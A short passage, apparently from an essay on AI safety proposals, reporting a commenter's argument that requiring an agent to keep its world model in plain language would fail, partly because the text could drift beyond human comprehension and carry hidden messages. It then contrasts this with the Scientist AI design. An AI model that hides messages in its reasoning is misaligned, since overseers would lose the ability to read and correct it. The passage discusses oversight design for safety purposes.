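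Another commenter suggested requiring a language-model agent to keep its world model in ordinary language, equations and code, an idea that partly resembles Scientist AI. Ruthenis said he had considered this and expected it to fail because the wording would drift towards something people couldn't follow and the text could carry hidden messages. Even if designers prevented both, he thought the result would be terabytes of interconnected text that would take far more computing power to use than the world would have in the near future. Scientist AI avoids most of that computation because its Explainer puts only a few relevant statements into words for each question. The rest of what the Predictor has learned stays in its weights, and overseers would still need another way to read it.
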